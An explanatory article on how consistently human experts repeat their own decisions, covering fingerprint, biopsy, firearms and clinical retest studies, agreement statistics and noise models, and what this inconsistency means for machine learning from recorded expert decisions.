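# Whether human experts decide the same case the same way twice, and what that means for learning from their recorded decisions

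## What does it mean for an expert to decide consistently?

Expert consistency is the degree to which an expert makes the same decision when the same case comes up again. Researchers in medicine, psychology and forensic science have studied it for decades, usually by showing experts cases they have already decided and comparing the two answers. It matters to machine learning because developers train models on organisations' records of expert decisions. Some radiology tools, for example, learn to predict radiologists' diagnoses. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, modelled the decisions of call screeners at a child maltreatment hotline, who decide whether a social worker should investigate a report of abuse or neglect. In such a model, the screener's decision is the label, which is the answer the model learns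 to predict for a case.

A label depends partly on luck if the screener would have decided the same call differently on another day. Deciding it the same way every time would remove that luck, but the label may still be wrong.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each decision for each kind of case. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) writes a policy as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The probabilities for each state add up to 1. For an expert, the action is a decision and the state is a case. If a screener sends a social worker in response to 70% of calls of a certain kind and closes the other 30%, the screener's policy for those calls is (0.7, 0.3).

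A deterministic policy always gives the same decision for the same case. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats this as a special case of the general definition. A robot that can go left, down, right or up might choose among them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Under a deterministic policy, the probabilities might instead be 1, 0, 0 and 0, so it would always go left. Any policy that gives two or more decisions a nonzero probability is a varying one (textbooks say "stochastic").

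An expert with a deterministic policy always decides the same case the same way, but may decide different cases differently. For example, a screener with such a policy may close one call and send someone out on the next. Nobody observes the probabilities in an expert's policy. A file with one decision holds a single draw from that policy, so it doesn't show whether the expert would make that decision every time or made it by chance.

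### The same expert and the same case

Repeatability is how often one expert reaches the same decision when given the same case twice, and reproducibility is how often two experts reach the same decision on the same case. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) use the terms this way in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a study of specialists who compare fingerprints from crime scenes with prints from known people. Statisticians call the two measures intrarater and inter-rater reliability, and De-Arteaga's group calls them intra-expert and inter-expert consistency. High repeatability does not guarantee high reproducibility, because two screeners with different deterministic policies can each repeat all their own decisions and still disagree with each other on every call.

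Repeatability has to be tested deliberately, because an expert who remembers the first answer may simply give it again. Ulery and colleagues gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that the examiner had first judged about seven months earlier, without saying they were repeats. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) hid ten repeats among each examiner's 100 comparisons, gave the repeats new numbers, and left a median of 70 comparisons between the two showings. In both studies the examiner saw the same images again, so the case had not changed.

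Ordinary workplace records rarely show whether an expert would decide the same case the same way twice. They usually hold one decision per case, along with the recorded features, the facts about the case that made it into the data, which are often fewer than the expert saw. Imagine two calls to a child-protection hotline that match on the child's age, the family's earlier referrals and the type of allegation. One caller sounds terrified, and the other seems to be settling a score with a neighbour. A screener who always investigates calls like the first and always closes calls like the second has a deterministic policy over calls as heard. But if 30% of the calls with these recorded features are like the first and the rest are like the second, an analyst with only the records would see the screener investigate 30% of seemingly identical calls and close 70%, and might conclude that the screener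 is inconsistent.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this gap partial observability, because the agent observes only part of the true state. Here, the analyst sees only part of the case. Repeatability concerns the identical case shown again, so cases that merely look alike in the records cannot test it directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the related point that experts may be perfectly consistent even when a model fails to predict their decisions, since the model may be a poor fit for how they decide.

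### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The best-known vocabulary for varying judgments comes from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, whose 2021 book *Noise* defines noise as unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" matters, because people sometimes welcome variability. They don't welcome it in a diagnosis: if two doctors give one patient two different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. Bias, in this vocabulary, is the average error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an editorial that applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, give the arithmetic that connects the two:

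mean squared error = bias² + noise²

If a clinician's tumour outlines are 3 mm too wide on average, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25 mm². Most of that error is noise, which contributes 16 mm², while bias contributes 9 mm².

Noise has three parts, which *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) explains for reviewers of grant applications. Level noise is the persistent tendency of some reviewers to score higher or lower than others, whatever the application. Pattern noise depends on the combination of reviewer and application, as when one reviewer is harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals and another is harsher on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the variation that one reviewer would show in scoring the same application on different days.

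Accounts differ slightly on where occasion noise sits. Hesselberg and colleagues list it next to the other two, while Wahid and colleagues count it as a part of pattern noise. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books likewise describes pattern noise as splitting into a stable part and an occasion part. Since the parts are independent, their squares add up:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

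Only occasion noise affects whether an expert decides the same case the same way twice. General harshness or a standing dislike of quantitative proposals affects both of the expert's answers in the same way, so it doesn't show up when researchers compare them. Hicklin and colleagues therefore treat a lack of repeatability and occasion noise as the same thing.

A comparison between colleagues, however, mixes all of these together. When each reviewer scores an application only once, no statistical method can separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise, because both appear as an unexplained score from one reviewer on one application. Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed nearly 135,000 grant reviews and traced just 3.1% of the variation in disagreement to stable reviewer tendencies. They left 55.2% as a residual, which could contain a good deal of either kind of noise.

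### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of repeated cases on which an expert's two decisions match. The flip rate is the share on which they differ. Both depend on how finely the researcher divides the answers into categories. In a study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners repeated 89.7% of their answers when asked only whether a print was good enough to identify someone. The figure fell to 84.6% when the researchers split the "no" answers into two grades.

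Percentage agreement also includes matches that would happen by luck, since even someone who guesses will sometimes guess the same way twice. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, tries to remove them:

κ = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no decision, pₑ is the share of "yes" answers on the first occasion times the share on the second, plus the same product for "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

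Gwet's *Intrarater Reliability* (2008) gives the example of a medical student who examined 100 people twice for lung abnormalities. The student found an abnormality both times in 74 people and neither time in 15, so the two answers agreed for a proportion of 0.89. The student answered "present" 75 times on the first occasion and 84 times on the second. Chance agreement is therefore 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.67, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67), or about 0.67. The table lists this student between two hypothetical ones. All three changed their answers for 11 people, ten from absent to present and one the other way, and they differ only in the mix of people they examined.

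| Who the student examines | Present both times | Absent both times | Changed | Percentage agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormalities in about half | 45 | 44 | 11 | 89% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Gwet's example | 74 | 15 | 11 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Abnormalities in nearly everyone | 88 | 1 | 11 | 89% | 0.87 | 0.12 |

Kappa can fall sharply while percentage agreement stays the same, including in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, nearly always on "yes", but had a kappa of only 0.18. If the 53 matching answers were instead split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa would be 0.77.

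Percentage agreement and kappa can each mislead when read alone. A student who wrote "present" for everyone without looking up would score 100% agreement, so high agreement proves little when most cases have the same answer. But a low kappa can be unfair too. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa gives raters no credit for agreeing on "yes", even though they may agree because they correctly see that most cases are "yes". Critics also consider kappa's model of chance unrealistic because it assumes that raters always guess. Other corrections use different models of chance. For the student in the middle row, Gwet gets 0.78 from a coefficient that sets chance agreement at one half for any two-way decision, and 0.84 from a third statistic, AC1. Ulery and colleagues chose percentage agreement as their main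 measure because it needs no model of chance.

For numerical scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation. This is the variance between cases divided by the sum of that variance and the variance among repeated scores of one case. In Gwet's example, a laboratory measures the cholesterol of ten people twice and gets an intraclass correlation of 0.973, so 97.3% of the variation comes from real differences between the people. Like kappa, the measure has the weakness that it depends on the caseload. If a rater's repeated scores of one case have a variance of 1 and the variance between cases is 9, the intraclass correlation is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the same rater scores a more uniform set of cases, with a variance of 1, it drops to 0.5, although the rater is just as consistent.

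### The flip rate of a two-way decision

Suppose an expert faces a decision with two possible answers and gives one of them with probability P. The second decision can differ from the first in two ways. The expert gives that answer and then the other, with probability P × (1 − P), or the other answer first, with probability (1 − P) × P. Adding these gives

flip rate = 2P(1 − P)

Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between‑expert disagreement*, use this formula in their model of repeated diagnoses. The flip rate is zero when P is 0 or 1, which is to say when the policy is deterministic, and it peaks at 50% when P is one half. (With more than two possible answers, the flip rate is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.)

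The derivation assumes that the second decision is drawn independently from the same policy as the first. Litvinova and colleagues state that the expert must either not know that the case is a repeat or have forgotten the first decision. An expert who remembers it will flip less often than the formula predicts. New training between the two decisions can make flips more frequent, and an expert who has switched entirely from one rule to its opposite would flip on every case.

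An average flip rate doesn't show how the flips are spread across cases. Litvinova and colleagues analysed radiologists who read the same mammograms twice, months apart, and whose median flip rate was 21%. Two radiologists could both have that rate even if their flips were spread quite differently across the mammograms.

One radiologist is a little unsure about every mammogram and gives the usual answer with a probability of about 0.88. The chance that two readings of the same mammogram differ is then 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21%. The other radiologist is certain about 58% of the mammograms, always giving each of these the same answer, and in effect tosses a coin for the remaining 42%. Half of the coin tosses come out differently the second time, which also makes 21%.

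The difference affects how often each radiologist is right. If the usual answer is always right, and so are the certain ones, the radiologist with the even doubt is right 88% of the time and the one with the coin tosses 79% of the time (58% plus half of 42%). Showing each radiologist the mammograms they flipped on twice more, again without their recognising them, could tell the two apart. The one with the even doubt would flip on 21% of these mammograms, and the one with the coin tosses on 50%. Fingerprint examiners, at least, seem closer to the radiologist with the coin tosses, because Ulery and colleagues found that their changes of mind were concentrated on particular pairs of prints.

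### The variable expert and the fixed expert

An expert's accuracy also doesn't determine their flip rate. Experts who are right on 80% of two-way decisions can have an average flip rate anywhere from 0% to 32%, depending on how their errors are spread across cases. The rate is 32% for a hypothetical expert who has the same 20% risk of error on every case. It is 0% for one who is always right on 80% of the cases and always wrong on the other 20%.

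The variable expert has a 20% chance of error on each decision, whatever the case. The fixed expert always gets the same 20% of cases wrong and the rest right. If each expert decides the same 100 cases twice, the expected results are as follows.

| | Variable expert | Fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong both times | 4 | 20 |
| Right once, wrong once | 32 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 32% | 0% |

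The variable expert and the fixed expert each decide about 20 of the 100 cases wrongly in a single pass, so counting errors can't distinguish them. We can distinguish them by applying the equation for bias and noise to each case, scoring a wrong decision as an error of 1. The variable expert's error on each case has an average of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, so the mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.16 = 0.20. The fixed expert's error is always 1 on 20 of the cases and always 0 on the other 80, so the mean squared error is also 0.20, but all of it is bias. The fixed expert has a deterministic policy and never tries the other decision on any case, so the records lack what statisticians call overlap.

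Comparing either expert with a colleague can mislead. A colleague who is always right would agree with the variable expert on 80% of cases, even though the variable expert would decide only 68% of cases the same way twice. A colleague who makes the same errors as the fixed expert would agree with the fixed expert on every case, including the 20 they both get wrong.

No real expert fits either description exactly, but how often experts repeat a mistake shows roughly where they fall between the two. The variable expert repeats 20% of errors and the fixed expert repeats all of them. When the fingerprint examiners had wrongly ruled out a true match, they did so again on 30% of the retests, though they had more than two answers to choose from.

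## How often do experts change their decision when they see the same case again?

In test-retest studies, fingerprint examiners change about one decision in ten when they see the same pair of prints again months later. Pathologists change about a third of their diagnoses when they reread a set of mostly difficult skin biopsies. Doctors who judge a child's circulation by eye, in seconds, usually give a different number the second time. A good part of the variation between professions comes from differences in the cases, delays and possible answers that the researchers chose.

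### Fingerprints

The retest by Ulery and colleagues shows in unusual detail what experts change their decisions to. A fingerprint examiner first decides whether a print from a crime scene has enough detail to be useful. If it does, the examiner compares it with a print from a known person and chooses identification (the same finger), exclusion (different fingers) or inconclusive. The researchers used prints from known sources, so they knew which pairs matched.

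The two prints came from different fingers in nine of each examiner's 25 repeated pairs and from the same finger in the other 16. The researchers picked most of the pairs at random but deliberately included up to five that the examiner had wrongly excluded the first time, so they report separate figures for each kind of decision and no overall repeat rate.

Examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most changes were about whether the prints held enough information for a conclusion. On the randomly chosen pairs from the same finger, for example, examiners had originally made 265 identifications. On the retest they repeated 236 of these, reached no conclusion on 20, and wrongly changed nine to exclusions. On the randomly chosen pairs from different fingers, examiners made no false identifications in 645 retests.

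The same thing happened with the earlier decision about whether a print was useful. Examiners could call a print good enough to identify someone, good enough only to exclude someone, or of no value. They repeated 93% of their "identify" decisions and 85% of their "no value" decisions, but only 55% of their "exclude only" decisions. They switched between "identify" and "no value" just 1% of the time.

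False identifications are the errors most likely to implicate an innocent person, and examiners made only six in the original test. The researchers retested four of them, one in a separate round after three months, and no examiner repeated the error. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if examiners repeated 30% of such errors, four retests would still produce no repeats 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

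False exclusions were much more common, and the researchers retested 226. Examiners repeated 68 of them (30%), corrected 47 to identifications, and reached no conclusion on the other 111. They wrongly excluded only 3% of the matching pairs they had not wrongly excluded the first time. An examiner was therefore about ten times as likely to wrongly exclude a matching pair if they had done so before.

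The variable expert would show no such gap, and the fixed expert would make errors only on the pairs they got wrong before. The examiners fall between the two, closer to the variable expert. But some of the tenfold difference comes from the examiners rather than the prints, because some examiners wrongly excluded far more matches than others.

This also makes a colleague a better check than the original examiner. Ulery's team estimated that a different examiner would repeat only 19% of the false exclusions. Requiring a second look to confirm every exclusion would cut the share of matching pairs wrongly excluded from 8.8% to 2.7% if the same examiner looked again, and to 1.7% if a colleague did.

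The changes were heavily concentrated on particular pairs. Leaving false exclusions aside, the examiners in the original test had all agreed about whether to identify 257 of the 389 matching pairs. On the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on two of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. The average pair had only two retests, so further retests would probably have turned up changes on more pairs. Examiners were also less likely to repeat decisions that they had rated as difficult. They repeated 92% of the identifications that they had rated as medium or easier and 69% of those that they had rated as difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%.

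### Skin and breast biopsies

Pathologists examine tissue under a microscope, and they can be shown the same glass slide again, unchanged. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) reports a study that used slides of moles and melanomas from 240 patients. Each pathologist read a set of 48 slides and, at least eight months later, reread either the full set or 36 slides from it, in a new order. The researchers did not tell them these were the same cases. They sorted the diagnoses into five classes, each with its own suggested treatment, and compared the two readings for 118 pathologists.

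Overall, the pathologists chose the same class again 67% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the first diagnosis.

| First diagnosis | Same class at the second reading |
|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% |
| III: severely abnormal mole, or melanoma still confined to the outer skin | 60% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% |

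The pathologists put 644 of their first readings in class II. At the second reading, they moved 170 of these down to class I and 247 up to a more serious class, including 65 to invasive melanoma. The suggested treatment for class II is to remove less than 5 mm of skin around the mole, compared with at least 1 cm for invasive melanoma.

Pathologists reading breast biopsies show a similar pattern. Forty-nine pathologists in eight US states read 60 biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, and 84% of their diagnoses of both ductal carcinoma in situ (an early cancer confined to the milk ducts) and harmless tissue with no abnormal cells. They repeated only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer.

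In both kinds of biopsy, as with the fingerprints, experts changed their middle answers most often. This is partly because a doubtful case can move in either direction from a middle category of the scale, but in only one direction from an end category.

Pathologists can also be far more consistent than this on a simpler task. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course judged how much of a lung tumour carries PD-L1, a protein that doctors measure when choosing a treatment. They scored the same 15 samples on two days. Their two answers matched 95.9% of the time on whether the score reached 1%, and 91.4% of the time on whether it reached 50%. These pathologists had just been trained and waited only a day, and their two scores counted as matching if they fell on the same side of the cutoff.

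### Bullets and cartridge cases

Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes a large test of this skill by the Ames Laboratory and the FBI. The 173 volunteers made 20,130 comparisons, of which 5,700 tested repeatability. Examiners returned each packet by post with their conclusions, and the laboratory could later send them the same packet again without identifying it as a repeat.

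In *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), 105 examiners judged the same items again on a five-step scale, from identification through three grades of inconclusive to elimination (different guns fired the items). They repeated 78.3% of their decisions when the items came from the same gun and 64.5% when they came from different guns.

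These flip rates are much higher than the error rates in the same project. Chumbley and colleagues put false identifications at under 1% of comparisons between items from different guns. At that rate, fewer than 2% of repeats could contain a false identification on either occasion, yet examiners changed 35.5% of their answers. Nearly all of those changes must have involved an inconclusive answer, because a change between elimination and identification would include a false identification.

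Monson and colleagues conclude that examiners' decisions are trustworthy, in the sense that examiners are unlikely to identify items from different guns as a match or eliminate items from the same gun. The figures support that claim, but it covers only serious errors. Examiners were much less consistent in choosing between "elimination" and "inconclusive". That choice can matter a great deal to a suspect, because an elimination clears the suspect's gun and an inconclusive result does not.

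### Recovery after cardiac arrest and capillary refill

Two medical studies from 2025 found very different levels of consistency. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 specialists about patients whose hearts had been restarted but who later died in hospital, most of them because doctors had withdrawn life support. The specialists estimated each patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, using a seven-level scale from no chance to above 50%.

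The researchers showed the same specialists 34 cases a second time, at least a year later, without telling them the cases were repeats. The specialists typically gave the same answer or moved by one level. The median change was zero levels, and the middle half of the changes ran from zero to one.

The specialists had less room to vary than a seven-level scale suggests. About three-quarters of their estimates were in the lowest three levels, which cover chances of 5% or less. A specialist who thinks most of these patients were beyond saving will repeat many low estimates without having to make fine distinctions. A change of one level could still matter, because the researchers' main question was whether a patient had at least a 1% chance, and that threshold falls between the second and third levels. The researchers had chosen this scale after a pilot, partly because experts answered it more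 consistently than the alternatives.

Although the specialists were consistent with themselves, they often disagreed with each other. Three or four of them reviewed each case, and in 45.7% of cases their estimates were at least two levels apart.

*Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test* (Meyer, Stahre and colleagues, 2025) studied a much quicker judgment. In the capillary refill test, a doctor presses on a child's skin for several seconds, lets go, and estimates how long the colour takes to return. A time of more than two seconds can be a sign of poor circulation. The researchers filmed the test on 15 children and showed the films in one sitting to 62 hospital staff, including 15 paediatricians. Three of the films appeared twice, three to seven places apart, and nobody told the staff about the repeats.

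When the doctors saw the same film again, 20%, 27% or 13% of them gave the same number of seconds, depending on the film. They were more consistent when they only had to call the refill "normal", "slow" or "definitely sluggish", and 33%, 67% and 53% chose the same word again. Someone choosing among the three words at random would match a third of the time, so the doctors did no better than chance on the first film. These percentages are rough because the samples are small, with 33% representing five doctors out of 15.

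Clinical experience did not clearly make people more consistent. Medical secretaries gave the same estimate, in seconds, on 13% to 33% of repeats, about as often as the doctors, and assistant nurses did so on 38% to 69%. Part of the assistant nurses' higher consistency may come from rounding, since both they and the secretaries tended to answer in whole seconds, which are easier to repeat than finer estimates.

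The cardiac specialists were much more consistent than the doctors watching films, even though they waited at least a year before seeing the same cases again and the doctors waited only minutes, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. The differences between the tasks are more relevant. The specialists saw a full case history with brain scans, could ask questions, and spent an average of about 14 minutes on each estimate. The doctors saw a short film and had no stopwatch, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that counting seconds while watching a colour change splits attention between two demanding tasks. The measures also differed. A specialist could move by a level on a good many cases and still have a median change of zero, while a doctor had to repeat a number exactly.

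### Comparing professions

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals made the same judgment twice under conditions reasonably close to their everyday work. Most of the studies came from medicine, psychology, meteorology, human resources and business. Average reliability varied by field, and it also differed between studies that repeated cases within one session and those that repeated them days or months later. But the studies varied so much in design and quality that Ashton called knowledge of this basic property of human judgment "quite meager".

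The later studies vary just as much, which makes it risky to rank the professions by their repeat rates.

| Decision | Time between showings | Possible answers | Same answer again |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-L1 score above or below a cutoff | 1 day | 2 | 91% to 96% |
| Is the fingerprint good enough to identify someone? | About 7 months | 2 | 90% |
| Do the fingerprints match? | About 7 months | 3 | 90% for the same finger, 86% for different fingers |
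| Breast biopsy | At least 9 months | 4 | 53% to 92%, depending on the diagnosis |
| Skin biopsy | At least 8 months | 5 | 67% |
| Did the same gun fire both items? | A later round | 5 | 78% for the same gun, 65% for different guns |
| Capillary refill in words | Minutes | 3 | 33% to 67%, depending on the film |
| Capillary refill in seconds | Minutes | Any number | 13% to 27%, depending on the film |

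Most of the gap in this table between fingerprint examiners and pathologists reading skin biopsies disappears if both groups answer a two-way question. Elmore and colleagues published the full table of first and second readings, so their five classes can be merged into two: invasive melanoma (classes IV and V) and everything else. The pathologists' two readings then match 88% of the time instead of 67%, close to the fingerprint examiners' 90%. The readings are the same, but changes between classes that have been merged no longer count. Having fewer classes also produces more matches by chance. That explains only part of the improvement, because kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rises from 0.58 to 0.74.

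Repeat agreement also depends on where the boundaries between categories lie. *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* (Elmore, Elder and colleagues, 2018) re-sorted the same pathologists' readings of invasive melanomas under a newer edition of the official staging rules. The old rules separated the earlier stage from the later one by a thickness of 1 mm and by whether dividing cells were visible. The new rules lowered the threshold to 0.8 mm and dropped the check for dividing cells, which pathologists may not spot reliably in thin melanomas. Repeat agreement rose from 59% to 64% for the earlier stage and from 74% to 77% for the later stage, though the second rise is small enough to be due to chance.

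Dividing the rate at which experts disagree with themselves by the rate at which they disagree with colleagues gives a fairer comparison between professions, because both rates are based on much the same cases and possible answers. The result would be 100% if all experts had the same probability of making each possible decision on a given case, and 0% if they always repeated their own decisions but sometimes disagreed with one another.

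Pathologists reading skin biopsies disagreed with their own earlier reading 33% of the time and with a colleague's 45% of the time, so they disagreed with themselves 73% as often as with a colleague. For breast biopsies first diagnosed as atypia, this ratio is 82%. Ulery and colleagues report a ratio of about 70% for fingerprints from different fingers. For firearms, the ratio calculated from Monson and colleagues' figures is 66% when the items came from the same gun and 56% when they came from different guns.

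The professions look rather similar on this measure. In each of them, experts disagree with their own earlier decisions more than half as often as they disagree with another expert. This ratio is lowest for firearms examiners comparing items from different guns, so lasting differences between examiners matter most there. Two examiners agreed on only 36.5% of those comparisons.

Some studies use measures that do not allow a comparison between how often experts agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. In *Reliability of subjective evaluation in assessing elite table tennis players' performance* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), six skilled players rated strokes from professional matches on a five-point scale and rated some of the clips again three weeks later. The correlation between a player's two sets of ratings was between about 0.6 and 0.86. Agreement between different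 players was low, with kappas from 0.01 to 0.39. The players may have agreed with themselves much more than with each other, but these figures cannot establish that, because a correlation ignores any overall shift in the ratings. If a player marked every stroke exactly one point lower the second time, the correlation would be 1, but all of those changes would count as disagreements in kappa.

### What pushes the figures up or down

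#### Memory

How far memory lowers the flip rate depends on how many repeats the experts recognise. If they recognise a share m of them and always copy their first answer on those, then

observed flip rate = (1 − m) × true flip rate

Suppose an expert would change 20% of their decisions on seeing the same cases again, but recognises a quarter of the cases and repeats the earlier decision on those. The expert would then appear to change only 15%. This calculation assumes that experts are equally likely to recognise every case. If they remember the puzzling ones best, the measured rate is even further below the true rate, because those are the cases on which they would otherwise change their decision.

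The fingerprint study gives a rough idea of how much a long delay matters. During the original test, examiners happened to see the same crime-scene print twice on 900 occasions, usually about a week apart. In 92.2% of these, they gave the same answer both times about whether the print was good enough to identify someone, compared with 89.7% after seven months. So most of the inconsistency appeared within days, and the extra months added only 2.5 percentage points, which includes any real change in how the examiners worked over that time.

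Memory is a bigger worry for the PD-L1 course, where pathologists scored only 15 samples and saw them again after a day. The doctors who watched the capillary refill films saw the repeats within minutes and still rarely gave the same number, even though any memory of the first showing should have helped them.

An expert can also expect repeats without recognising them. According to *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022), the invitation letter told firearms examiners that the study would measure repeatability. They did not know which packets were repeats, but they had a reason to take care to apply the same standard throughout.

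#### Hard cases

Researchers tend to choose difficult cases because they learn little from easy ones about where experts go wrong. This lowers the repeat rate. The fingerprint examiners, for example, repeated 92% of their easier identifications and 69% of their difficult ones. If a tenth of the identifications are difficult, the overall rate is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 69%, or about 90%. If half are difficult, the same examiners' overall rate is about 81%.

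The skin biopsies are an extreme example. A panel of three specialists put only 10% of the study's cases in class I, but in a large US health plan, 83% of such diagnoses were class I. Weighting each class's repeat rate by its share of the health plan's diagnoses raises the overall repeat rate from 67% to about 72%.

Even 72% probably understates how often pathologists would repeat a diagnosis in everyday practice. Two-thirds of the class I diagnoses in the study were on slides that the specialists had put in a more serious class. Many of those must have been doubtful cases, which lower the repeat rate for class I. In a clinic, most class I diagnoses would be of plainly harmless moles, which pathologists should find easier to diagnose the same way twice.

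Experts repeat their decisions more often when the cases are easy, as the cardiac arrest study may show. The repeat rate therefore depends on how hard the cases are as well as on the expert. Estimating how often the decisions in a hospital's or laboratory's records would have come out differently requires repeats drawn from that organisation's ordinary cases.

#### Who takes part

Most of these experts were volunteers, and many left before the retest. In the firearms study, 105 examiners, or 42%, stayed long enough for researchers to measure repeatability, according to the re-analysis. That percentage implies that about 250 examiners started, more than the 173 whose comparisons Chumbley and colleagues counted. People who volunteer for a long test of their skill and finish it may be more careful or more confident than their colleagues, so their results may make the profession look better than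 it is.

The fingerprint study shows that this guess can be wrong. Of the 169 examiners in the original test, the 72 who took the main retest had been less accurate the first time than those who didn't. They had wrongly excluded 8.8% of matching pairs, compared with 6.4% for the rest. Employers had also encouraged or required some of the 72 to take part, so not all of them were volunteers.

The number of pathologists in the skin study also fell, from 187 at the first reading to 118 in the comparison, mostly because the researchers left out 50 whom they had assigned to read digital images the second time. Those 50 would not have seen quite the same case again. People dropping out explains only a small part of the fall.

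#### Working conditions

Experts being tested lack much of what they normally rely on. The pathologists had one slide per patient and could not order further laboratory tests or ask a colleague. The fingerprint examiners could not go back to an earlier decision, although in a real investigation they would usually have hours or days to catch a slip before reporting it. Ulery and colleagues therefore think their figures may understate how repeatable examiners' decisions are in practice. They also point out that people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual to reach a conclusion, or may be more cautious.

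Repeating a case exactly is hard. The cardiac specialists could ask the presenter for more information, so a different question at the second meeting could have brought out different facts. In the skin study, one of the five sets of slides was lost in the post, so 11 pathologists read neighbouring slices of the same tissue instead. Leaving out those pathologists changes the result only from 66.9% to 67.1%.

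## Why does the same expert decide differently, and on which cases?

Experts mostly change their decisions on cases where the evidence is mixed, and their colleagues tend to disagree on these cases too. Laboratory experiments suggest that much of this variation is noise in how people perceive and weigh evidence, which nobody could predict from a record of the case. Some of the variation comes from circumstances that an organisation could record, such as the decision the expert made just before.

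Whether an expert's inconsistency is predictable matters to anyone who learns from the records. A judge who grants every borderline request in the morning and refuses every one in the afternoon would often decide a repeated request differently, but an analyst who knew the time of each hearing could predict every one of those decisions. If the judge tossed a coin instead, recording more about each hearing would not help the analyst predict the outcome.

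### Sampling cues

Litvinova and colleagues explain changes of mind with the self-consistency model, which assumes that an expert never takes in everything about a case at once. The expert picks up an odd number of cues, n, each pointing to one of two answers, and chooses the answer that most of them favour. For a radiologist, a cue might be the blurred edge of a lump or its similarity to one in an earlier patient. When the case comes back months later, the expert picks up n cues again and may get a different mix.

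If each cue has a probability p of pointing to the right answer, the expert's probability of deciding correctly, P, is the probability that more than half of the n cues do so:

P = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, adding up the terms from h = (n + 1)/2 to h = n

Here C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h cues out of n. Putting P into the flip-rate formula, 2P(1 − P), gives these results for an expert who samples five cues.

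| Cues that point to the right answer | Chance of a right decision | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 30% | 16% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

An expert who sees the same case twice is most likely to decide differently when the cues are evenly split, and almost never does when nearly all of them agree, even on the wrong answer. Litvinova's group calls a case "kind" if its cues tend to point to the right answer and "wicked" if they tend to point to the wrong one. In the top row, the expert is wrong 99% of the time but would still do very well in a test of repeatability.

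Sampling more cues makes the expert more consistent on both kind and wicked cases, but more accurate only on kind ones. With nine cues instead of five, the flip rate in the 70% and 30% rows falls from 27% to 18%. The chance of a right decision rises from 84% to 90% on the kind case. It falls from 16% to 10% on the wicked case, where a smaller sample is more likely to lead the expert to the right answer by chance.

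Confidence in this model depends on how lopsided the sample was. If a share p̂ of the sampled cues points to the right answer, then

confidence = 1 − √(p̂(1 − p̂))

Confidence is 1 when all five cues agree, 0.6 when they split four to one and 0.51 when they split three to two. The mixed cues that lower an expert's confidence also divide colleagues, even though the expert doesn't know what they think of the case. Low confidence, disagreement between experts and changes of mind should therefore occur on the same cases.

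This could easily have turned out to be false, since experts who follow different fixed rules can disagree without ever changing their own answers.

### Mammograms and spine X-rays

Litvinova's group tested the predictions on data from two earlier studies. In one, 102 radiologists each read 109 mammograms and decided whether to call each woman back for more tests. Three to nine months later, they read a second set of 110, without knowing that 46 or 58 of these were repeats. The median radiologist changed 21% of the repeated decisions, and the middle half of the radiologists changed between 14% and 28%. In the other study, 13 radiologists and chiropractors read 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and changed 13% of their decisions.

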